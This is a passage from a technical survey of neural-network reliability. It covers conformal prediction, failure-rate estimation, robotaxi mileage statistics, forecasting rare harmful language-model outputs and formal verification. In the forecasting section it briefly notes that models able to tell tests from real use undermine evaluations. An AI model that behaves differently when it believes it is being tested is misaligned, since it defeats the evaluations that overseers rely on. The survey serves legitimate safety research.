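| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

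Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, when the network answered only half the questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. Confidence from Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

Jones and colleagues trace this to the large number of confident mistakes in the worst groups. They prove that, for certain symmetric distributions of confidence, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. When they first trained networks to have similar accuracy in every group, using a method called group DRO, accuracy rose in all the groups as the networks abstained more. However, this training requires someone to define the groups and label each training example with its group.

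### Language models

A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, so a conformal set can be valid but too large to use. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) calibrated sets on 3,000 examples from a question-answering dataset, with a coverage target of 90%. Its baseline method adds tokens, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a threshold of 0.9847, which was chosen by calibration. The sets included the correct token 91.2% of the time but contained 847 tokens on average.

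The paper proposes considering only a smaller list of tokens. If the correct token is on the list with probability p, coverage is at least (1 − α) · p. For example, with a 90% target and a list that includes the correct token 95% of the time, the guarantee falls to 85.5%.

Open-ended answers are harder because nobody can list every wording of a correct answer. One approach builds a set from several sampled answers. But if none of the samples is correct for 20% of the questions, no threshold can bring coverage to 90%. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that some methods avoid this limit by loosening the definition of a correct answer, which can let incomplete or misleading answers count as correct.

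Conformal factuality removes doubtful claims from a model's answers and aims for the remaining claims to be all true in at least a chosen share of answers. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrated this method on questions about inventions and landmarks together. The method met its target on average but not within each category. A version that adapts to the prompt also met the overall target and came much closer to it in each category. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns of the same problem with easy and hard prompts, and addresses it by applying the approach of Gibbs and colleagues to features of the prompt.

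Methods that let a language model abstain can also differ in what they guarantee. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* points out that an earlier method limits the probability that the model both answers and is wrong. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong. It answers wrongly on only 5% of all questions, but a user who receives an answer has a 50% chance of being misled. The paper instead aims to guarantee how often the model is right when it answers.

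## Estimating how often a network fails

Conformal prediction reaches a chosen error rate by enlarging its prediction sets. A developer may instead want to know how often a finished network fails without this adjustment. Random sampling can estimate this rate with an error bound, which a search for corner cases cannot provide.

The tester draws inputs at random from the operational distribution, which is the distribution of inputs the network receives in use, and counts the failures. If 50 of 1,000 inputs fail, the estimated failure rate is 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.6% to 6.4%. The calculation does not depend on the size of the network.

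### The rule of three

If no test fails, the estimated failure rate and its standard error are both zero, but the true rate may still be above zero. A network that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests.

A network with failure rate r passes n independent tests with probability (1 − r)^n. To find an upper limit, we look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

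- (1 − r)^n = 0.05
- n · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than that, at least 95% of such sets of n tests would have found a failure. A similar calculation gives a limit of about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

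By this rule, 3,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% on the overall failure rate. But if only 1% of the tests used night images, those 30 tests give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate at night. A network that got 8% of night images wrong would still have an 8% chance of passing all 30. Lowering the bound for night images to 0.1% takes 3,000 night images without a failure, or about 300,000 images in all if the tester doesn't sample night images separately.

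The tests must also be independent. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they may all show the same street in the same weather.

### Correcting for a guided search

Inputs from a guided search don't fit this formula, because the program picks inputs that are likely to cause a failure. DeepXplore found a disagreement for all 2,000 of its Android seeds, but this doesn't mean that the networks disagree on every app. If a guided search finds no failures, 3/n isn't a valid upper limit on the failure rate either, since the search may have missed inputs that cause failures.

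Importance sampling corrects for the guidance if the tester knows how probable each input is, both in use and in the search. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the formula, which in the case of failures is

failure rate = average over the guided tests of [p(x) / q(x)] · fail(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of input x in use, q(x) is its probability in the guided tests, and fail(x) is 1 if the network fails on x and 0 otherwise. The running example illustrates this with two inputs:

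| Input | Result | Probability in use | Probability in guided tests | Weight p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | Passes | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (4, 3) | Fails | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |

About 500 of 1,000 guided tests will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Random sampling would need ten million tests to be as precise.

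The correction works badly if the search rarely selects some of the failures. Suppose that one in every 1,000 inputs the network receives in use is (6.5, 3.5), where the scores tie, but the guided search selects it only once in 100,000 tests. The true failure rate is now 0.0011. In 99% of runs, 1,000 guided tests never include (6.5, 3.5), so the estimate stays near 0.0001 and its standard error still looks small.

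A simulator can supply the probabilities because its programmers decide how often it rains or how large the sensor errors are, but nobody knows the probability of a particular photograph.

Adaptive stress testing, developed for aircraft collision avoidance, uses known probabilities to look for the most likely failure. A learning program chooses the disturbances at each step of a simulation, such as sensor errors or another aircraft's turns. It receives a reward for causing a failure, and the reward is larger when the disturbances are more probable, as measured by the sum of their log probabilities. A collision that needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each has a probability of 0.001, so it ranks above one that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001. The probability of the failure found is only a lower bound on the failure rate, because other sequences of disturbances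 may also end in a collision.

### Very low failure rates

Some required failure rates are too low to confirm by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that must have at most a 10^−9 probability of failing in a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10^10 hours. At that rate, testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

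Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement at ten inputs per second. The 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows down because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. Later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an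 error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a limit of 10^−9 per hour leaves a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also warn that a measured reliability applies only to the environment that the tests represent, and that a repair can introduce a new fault, so hours of failure-free testing before the repair may not count afterwards. The warning about repairs seems especially relevant to neural networks, since retraining can change every weight.

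Testing can still measure more modest failure rates. Showing that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 hours requires 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which ten machines can complete in about four months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all of them. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their strict standard would take only 1.3 years. A network that reads occasional medical scans might be similar. However, someone also has to decide whether each output is right, which can take much longer than running the network.

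### The mileage argument

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10^−8) miles, or 275 million, without a death to show that its rate is lower. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

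Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven that far. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Waymo has said its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, which would take the total past 275 million in early July.

But *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. Even without the Dallas crash, which happened in August 2026, at least two deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles. With two deaths, the upper limit is 6.3/n, or 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. Dividing deaths by miles gives only 0.7, which is below the human rate, so there are still too few miles to tell which rate is lower. After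 three deaths, a fleet needs about 710 million miles to bring the upper limit below the human rate of 1.09.

Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes. If we leave them out, the fleet has had no failures in 275 million miles. But a fair comparison must also leave out the deaths that human drivers were involved in but did not cause. If those made up half of the total, the human rate would halve and the required distance would double to 550 million miles.

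The evidence is much better for more common events. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. These are the company's own figures, but Clubic also describes a study by an American insurers' research institute that found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds over 50 million miles.

The averages hide differences between cities. In the insurers' study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'. Waymo lists 80.6 million driverless miles in Phoenix up to March 2026 but only 5.4 million in Atlanta. Even if nobody died in Atlanta, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 56 deaths per 100 million miles there, about fifty times the human rate.

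The safety figures also come only from city streets. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. California later barred the cars from its freeways after incidents that included three of them entering a construction zone, according to the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА (*Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*, 2026). Driving on city streets without failures, for however many miles, can't put an upper bound on the failure rate in freeway construction zones.

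### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Companies often test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, but the models may answer billions a day. If a model gives 1,000 test answers without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to three million failures in a billion answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get a safe answer on one attempt and a harmful one on another. A tester can estimate the elicitation probability by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model's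 token probabilities.

The forecast uses the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assume that, among the highest scores,

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = a·ψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. Ten times as many queries multiplies the exponent by 0.75, from 4 to 3. If this continues, the exponent falls to 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and to 1.69 for one in 100,000, so one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−1.69, or about 2%.

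Small probabilities can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−5, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 10^−5)^100,000, or about 63%.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared these forecasts with the results for much larger sets. The table shows the average factor by which the forecasts were too high or too low. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

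| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |

The first and third rows concern one exact harmful sentence, and the second concerns a key word within it. An average error of a factor of 50 is large, although 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. Those forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted those that contained the key word. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 0.5.

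These tests used sets at most a thousand times the size of those used to make the forecasts, so forecasts for billions of queries remain untested. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or if the model can tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could distinguish the two far better than chance.

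### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Elicitation probabilities don't help if the model always picks its most probable token, because each query then elicits a given output with probability 0 or 1, and the only randomness is in which queries arrive. Wu and Hilton study this case by estimating how often a random input makes a small language model choose a particular token, when the true probability is between 10^−9 and 10^−5.

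They ran models with one, two and four layers on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions, such as random Spanish words or fragments of Python code, to get nearly exact answers to compare the estimates against. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One uses gradients to sample tokens that help produce the target more often, treating each input position separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high score for the target, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter. The first, simpler method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

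Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding any input that produces the token. One method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's internal state just before its last step for 65,536 random inputs. It splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial states. The estimate is the share of these that produce the token. However, uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, so some combinations might never occur in the real model.

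If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the error measure is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. Importance sampling had the smallest errors, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. A simpler method based on a bell curve barely beat giving every token the same estimate.

This ranking depends on an adjustment that is impossible in practice. Many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the error infinite, so Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without rescaling, using an error measure that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them. Quadratic logit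 decomposition overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the states in each of six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. The varied copies come from a distribution fitted to the model's real internal states, and a poor fit made some estimates far too low.

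The new method had smaller errors than quadratic logit decomposition on all three models when the measure penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When the measure penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants to avoid missing a catastrophic failure might therefore prefer quadratic logit decomposition, even though it is less accurate.

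These experiments concern single tokens, but most harmful behaviour takes many. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The method alters the model's internal state to make harmful answers common, samples answers from the altered model, and reweights them by importance sampling. This works because every answer has a known probability under both the original and the altered model.

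## Proving behaviour over a whole region of inputs

Random tests can bound a failure rate, but only a proof can cover every input in a region. The running example is small enough that we can work out its output for all possible inputs by hand.

### The complete map of the running example

Let a = x1 − x2 and b = x1 + x2. Then N11 = ReLU(a) and N12 = ReLU(b), which leaves four cases:

- If neither a nor b is positive, every neuron is off and the scores tie.
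- If only a is positive, N21 = 0.5a and N22 = 0, so the network assigns label 1.
- If only b is positive, N21 = 0 and N22 = 0.1b, so the network assigns label 2.
- If both are positive, N21 is on when a > 0.4b and N22 is on when a < 0.2b. The network assigns label 1 above 0.4b and label 2 below 0.2b, and the scores tie in between.

The rule requires label 1 whenever a is positive. The network therefore breaks it exactly when a is above zero but no higher than 0.4b. In terms of the original inputs, this happens when x2 is positive and x1 is greater than x2 but at most 7/3 times x2. In this region, the network assigns the wrong label if x1 is below 1.5 times x2 and no label otherwise.

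The earlier methods found parts of this answer. The search found single failures such as (4, 3). Grouping the failures suggested that the network fails when a is positive but less than a third of b, while the true limit is 0.4b. The gradient at (3, 1) is exact wherever b is positive and a exceeds 0.4b, but it does not show where that region ends. The softmax score was 0.60 for both the correct label at (3, 1) and the wrong one at (4, 3).

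The map also gives the failure rate once we choose a distribution over the inputs. If x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the network breaks the rule on 4/7, or 57%, of the inputs with x1 > x2. If every direction from the origin is equally likely, it breaks the rule on 12% of them.

### How verifiers work

Larger networks have too many activation patterns to check one by one, so verifiers try to rule out many at once.

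Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the sum that feeds each neuron and the neuron's output as separate unknowns. It first ignores the ReLUs and looks for values that satisfy the network's linear equations but violate the specification. It then repairs the neurons whose outputs aren't the ReLU of their sums. If repeated repairs to one neuron fail, it splits the problem into a case where the neuron is on and a case where it is off. It stops when it finds a counterexample or shows that no case contains one.

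Newer verifiers mostly calculate bounds. Suppose we want to prove that the running example assigns label 1 to every input with x1 between 1 and 5 and x2 between −5 and 0. In this region, a is between 1 and 10, b is between −4 and 5, and N12 is between 0 and 5. The sum feeding N22 is at most −0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0, so N22 is off. We then only have to show that the sum feeding N21 is always positive.

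| Method | Lower bound for the sum |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 |
| Straight-line bounds | −0.06 |
| Straight-line bounds, b ≤ 0 | 0.5 |
| Straight-line bounds, b > 0 | 0.3 |

The interval method combines the lowest value of a with the highest value of N12, which gives 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5. No input produces both values, because a is 1 only at (1, 0), where N12 is also 1.

The second method keeps track of how a and b depend on the same inputs. It can't handle the bend in N12 directly, so it uses the straight line 5(b + 4)/9, which is never below N12 in this range. The bound improves to −0.06, which is still not enough. Splitting the region at b = 0 removes the bend, because N12 is zero on one side and equal to b on the other. Both bounds are then positive, which completes the proof.

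The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps and runs them on graphics processors. A neuron that may be on or off also needs a straight line below its output, and the α part adjusts the slope of that line to get the best bound. The β part adds the condition that defines each case. In the case b ≤ 0, for example, x1 is at least 1, so a must be at least 2, and the bound rises from 0.5 to 1. If a case remains undecided, the program splits another neuron and continues until it proves every case, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

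### Why some proofs take too long

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a fast method for finding one whenever it exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can be chosen so that every clause, such as "p or q or not r", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) returns 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. Adding up one such neuron per clause gives the number of false clauses. Two more neurons per variable can exclude fractions, because between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at the two ends. If a verifier proves that at least one clause is false for every allowed input, the 3-SAT problem has no solution.

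NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical cases are easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers solved all 100 of the competition's random 3-SAT networks, which had up to 100 variables. α,β-CROWN came first in the main track. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The table shows its results on five sets of problems.

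| Networks | Parameters | Region | Settled | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight quantities | 186 of 186 | 116 seconds |
| Large photograph classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 | 20 minutes on average |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 | 100 seconds |
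| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | Small changes to each pixel | 36 of 45 | 480 seconds |
| Classifiers trained to be easy to verify | Not stated | Each pixel value changes by up to 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 38 of 60 | 6 minutes on average |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters were harder to verify than a classifier with 138 million, partly because attention uses operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. On traffic signs, the verifiers proved no properties, and all 36 of their results were counterexamples.

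Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually lowers its accuracy. One of the networks in the last row labels 83.5% of its test photographs correctly. Given up to 1,000 seconds per photograph, α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0% of them that the label stays correct under every change of up to 2/255. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

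A bug in the verifier can also make a proof wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN did so once. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT's result should be treated with caution because it made ten errors elsewhere, and false proofs would be hard to detect in this set because its organisers had removed most problems with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. They also note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers, so a network's real output may differ from the verified one very close to a boundary.

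### Finding properties to prove

A verifier needs a specification, and often nobody has written one. Gopinath and colleagues start from an output, such as label 1, and look for a precondition that guarantees it. Their preconditions are partial activation patterns, which fix some neurons as on or off and leave the rest free.

In the running example, the pattern "N11 on, N12 off" describes the region where a is positive and b is not, and it guarantees label 1 there. In general, a pattern that also fixes every neuron feeding the neurons it includes describes a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A pattern in a later layer can combine several such regions. For example, "N21 on, N22 off" covers both regions where the network assigns label 1.

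One way to find a pattern is to record the state of every neuron for a single input, then drop neurons from this record, working backwards from the last layer, as long as a solver can still prove the output. This may require many slow proofs. The alternative is to run the network on many examples and train a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to predict the output from the neurons in one layer. Each path through the tree that leads to only one output is a candidate pattern, and the solver needs to check only the best candidates.

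The candidates can be wrong. Gopinath and colleagues illustrate the method with five inputs to their example network:

| Input | N11 | N12 | Label 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | On | Off | Yes |
| (1, −1) | On | Off | Yes |
| (1, 0) | On | On | Yes |
| (0, 1) | Off | On | No |
| (4, 3) | On | On | No |

The rule "label 1 whenever N12 is off" fits all five, but it is false at (−1, 0), where the scores tie. A solver would find such a counterexample. Adding the condition "N11 on" gives a rule that holds everywhere. The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) have the same pattern in this layer but different labels, so no rule about this layer alone can separate them, and a complete account of label 1 needs the second layer.

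### The aircraft network

Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to one of the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The network has six layers of 50 neurons and chooses among five advisories. They trained a decision tree for each layer in about 45 seconds, using 384,221 example inputs.

One pattern in the fifth layer predicted "clear of conflict" and matched 109,417 of the inputs, or 28%. The solver could not prove that every input matching the pattern gets this prediction. After two rounds of refinement, which fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, the solver proved this for the refined pattern within five minutes. The refined pattern may match fewer inputs than the original.

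They also proved 3,600 narrower patterns that fixed neurons in earlier layers too, and each proof took about a minute. Together these patterns covered 5,532 inputs, fewer than two per pattern. Patterns that fix neurons in only one layer cover far more inputs, but they are harder to translate into ranges of distance, angle and speed.

A proved pattern can also shorten other proofs. Suppose the specification requires "clear of conflict" for every input in a region A. The solver can show that every input in A produces the pattern, and separately that the pattern always leads to that advisory. The first proof needs only the layers up to the pattern, and the second can be reused for other regions.

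| Property | Direct proof | With patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | No result after 12 hours | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 5 hours | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

The check of the first property followed the two steps exactly. For the other two properties, the pattern matched only part of the region, so the researchers divided it and ran many checks in parallel. The times in the last two rows are therefore elapsed times, and total computing time may have fallen much less than they did.

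An inferred property describes what the network does, which may not be what it should do. In the running example, a solver can prove that "N22 on" always leads to label 2, even at (4, 3), where label 2 is wrong. Gopinath and colleagues use inferred properties to study such errors. They took a handwritten 1 that a network read as a 2 and calculated a range for each pixel within which the network makes the same mistake. They also asked experts in the field whether the properties found for the aircraft network were desirable.

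### Prophecy

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the method into an automated tool. Its rules can also use numerical thresholds, such as "this neuron's output is at most 5.02". Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, provides the proofs.

On a small digit classifier, Prophecy took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that matched 4,332 training images. However, the rule concerns the network's last layer, which has ten neurons for the ten digits, so it comes close to restricting the label scores. A rule for the digit 2 in the previous layer was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine other digits and run out of time on the remaining three.

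These proofs cover only some of the images that satisfy the rule. Prophecy finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel and neuron among the matching training images, and checks only inputs within those limits. If the proof fails, it narrows the limits, eventually to a single image, for which the proof always succeeds. A user therefore has to look at the limits before relying on the result.

The tool can also extract rules from networks too large to verify. The researchers tried it on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to predict when it would classify photographs of cars and trucks correctly. A rule for correct answers was right for every matching training image but for only 67% of the matching test images. The published figures imply that CLIP was correct on 100 of the 149 test images, also 67%, so images that matched the rule were no more likely to be classified correctly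 than test images overall. With 263,168 neuron outputs per image and about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find coincidental patterns.

### Explanations with a proof

Solvers can also explain single predictions. An abductive explanation is a set of input features whose current values guarantee the predicted label, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee. Unlike a saliency map, it holds for every input that shares those values.

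For photographs, such a set may have to contain almost every pixel, because the other pixels could form any picture. VeriX, a tool from 2023, therefore lets each of the other pixels change by at most a chosen amount ε. In the running example at (3, 1), the full map gives the answer for each ε:

| ε | Inputs to hold fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | None |
| 0.25 | Either x1 or x2 |
| 0.5 | x2 |
| 1 | Both |

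The network assigns label 1 whenever x1 is above 7/3. With ε = 0.5 and x2 fixed at 1, x1 cannot fall below 2.5, so the label stays 1. If x1 is fixed at 3 instead, x2 could rise to 1.5, which would change the label. Each row is provably correct, but the explanation depends on ε, much as integrated gradients depend on the baseline. The second row also shows that there may be several minimal explanations, so an input missing from one may still matter.

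To find an explanation, a program frees one input at a time and calls a solver to check whether the label can now change. If the label can change, the program fixes that input again. An image of 784 pixels needs up to 784 calls, and the order of the pixels can affect the result. VeriX starts with the pixels that seem to affect the output least.

Gopinath and colleagues applied a similar procedure to a second-layer pattern in the aircraft network. With the distance and two angles fixed at particular values, the two aircraft's speeds did not affect the pattern. Experts confirmed that the corresponding "clear of conflict" property was valid and new to them. This result guarantees the advisory itself only if the solver also proved that the pattern always leads to it.

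Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2018, replace the proof with sampling. An anchor is a condition under which the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability. If x1 varies uniformly by up to 1 around (3, 1) while x2 stays fixed, the network assigns label 1 in 83% of cases. The condition "x2 = 1" is therefore an anchor at a target of 80%, although the formal explanation for ε = 1 needs both inputs. Finding anchors requires no access to the neurons, so the method works on networks of any size, but it only estimates how often the prediction holds, and that frequency depends on how the program draws its samples.

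### Compact proofs from an understanding of the network

Verifiers usually treat a network's weights as an arbitrary list of numbers. Someone who has worked out what computation the network's parts perform, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, may be able to write a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that had a single attention layer and were trained to return the largest of several numbers.

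The aim was to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy rather than estimate the accuracy from a sample. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that would take 64^4 (about 16.8 million) runs, and each extra number would multiply the number of runs by 64. If we know that the attention layer picks out the largest number and the rest of the network copies it, we can check these two steps separately, with far fewer cases.

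Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to test explanations, and cites further work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). This test avoids having to choose what replaces deleted pixels, but it requires a precisely defined distribution of inputs.

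The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, small parts of the computation that the explanation doesn't account for. Suppose ten of these each change a score by 0.05, up or down at random. Together they would typically change it by about 0.16, but a proof must allow for the worst case, 0.5. In a deeper network, these allowances can grow until the bound is useless. The researchers suggest estimating typical errors instead, but the result would no longer be a proof. They also haven't yet tried the method on networks with the feed-forward layers that ordinary language models use.

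### Choosing the region

Most of the competition's image problems use a small region around one photograph rather than a class of situations, because nobody can define "pedestrian" in pixels. In one set of problems, an indoor robot's camera moves by up to a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees. A proof for that region does not cover what the robot sees after rolling forward a centimetre.

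Regions for text have a similar weakness. For another set of 1,080 properties, researchers reworded questions to a chatbot, such as whether it is human, and turned each version into a list of 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains all the lists for one question. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. But a box can omit a rewording that nobody thought of, and it can include lists that don't correspond to any sentence. Some of the 662 counterexamples may therefore be failures that no user could cause.

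An image generator can describe more meaningful regions. One set of 21 verification problems joins a network that draws a car at a requested distance to a network that estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier then works with five numbers, the distance and four that control the surroundings, instead of thousands of pixels. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. However, a counterexample may mean that the generator drew the car at the wrong distance, and a proof doesn't cover roads that the generator can't draw, a limitation that simulators share.

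Even when the region is easy to specify, as for the aircraft network, the proof is only about the numbers the network receives. The first property in the table above covers distances from 36,000 to 60,760. If a faulty sensor reports 40,000 when the other aircraft is 4,000 away, the network still gives the advisory "clear of conflict", as the proof guarantees.

A proof about one advisory also doesn't establish that two aircraft will stay apart, because that depends on how they move afterwards. Some verification problems therefore include a model of the motion. In one set, the model of a small drone is itself a neural network, trained to approximate the drone's dynamics. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, but its 68 proofs apply to a drone that moves exactly as that network predicts.
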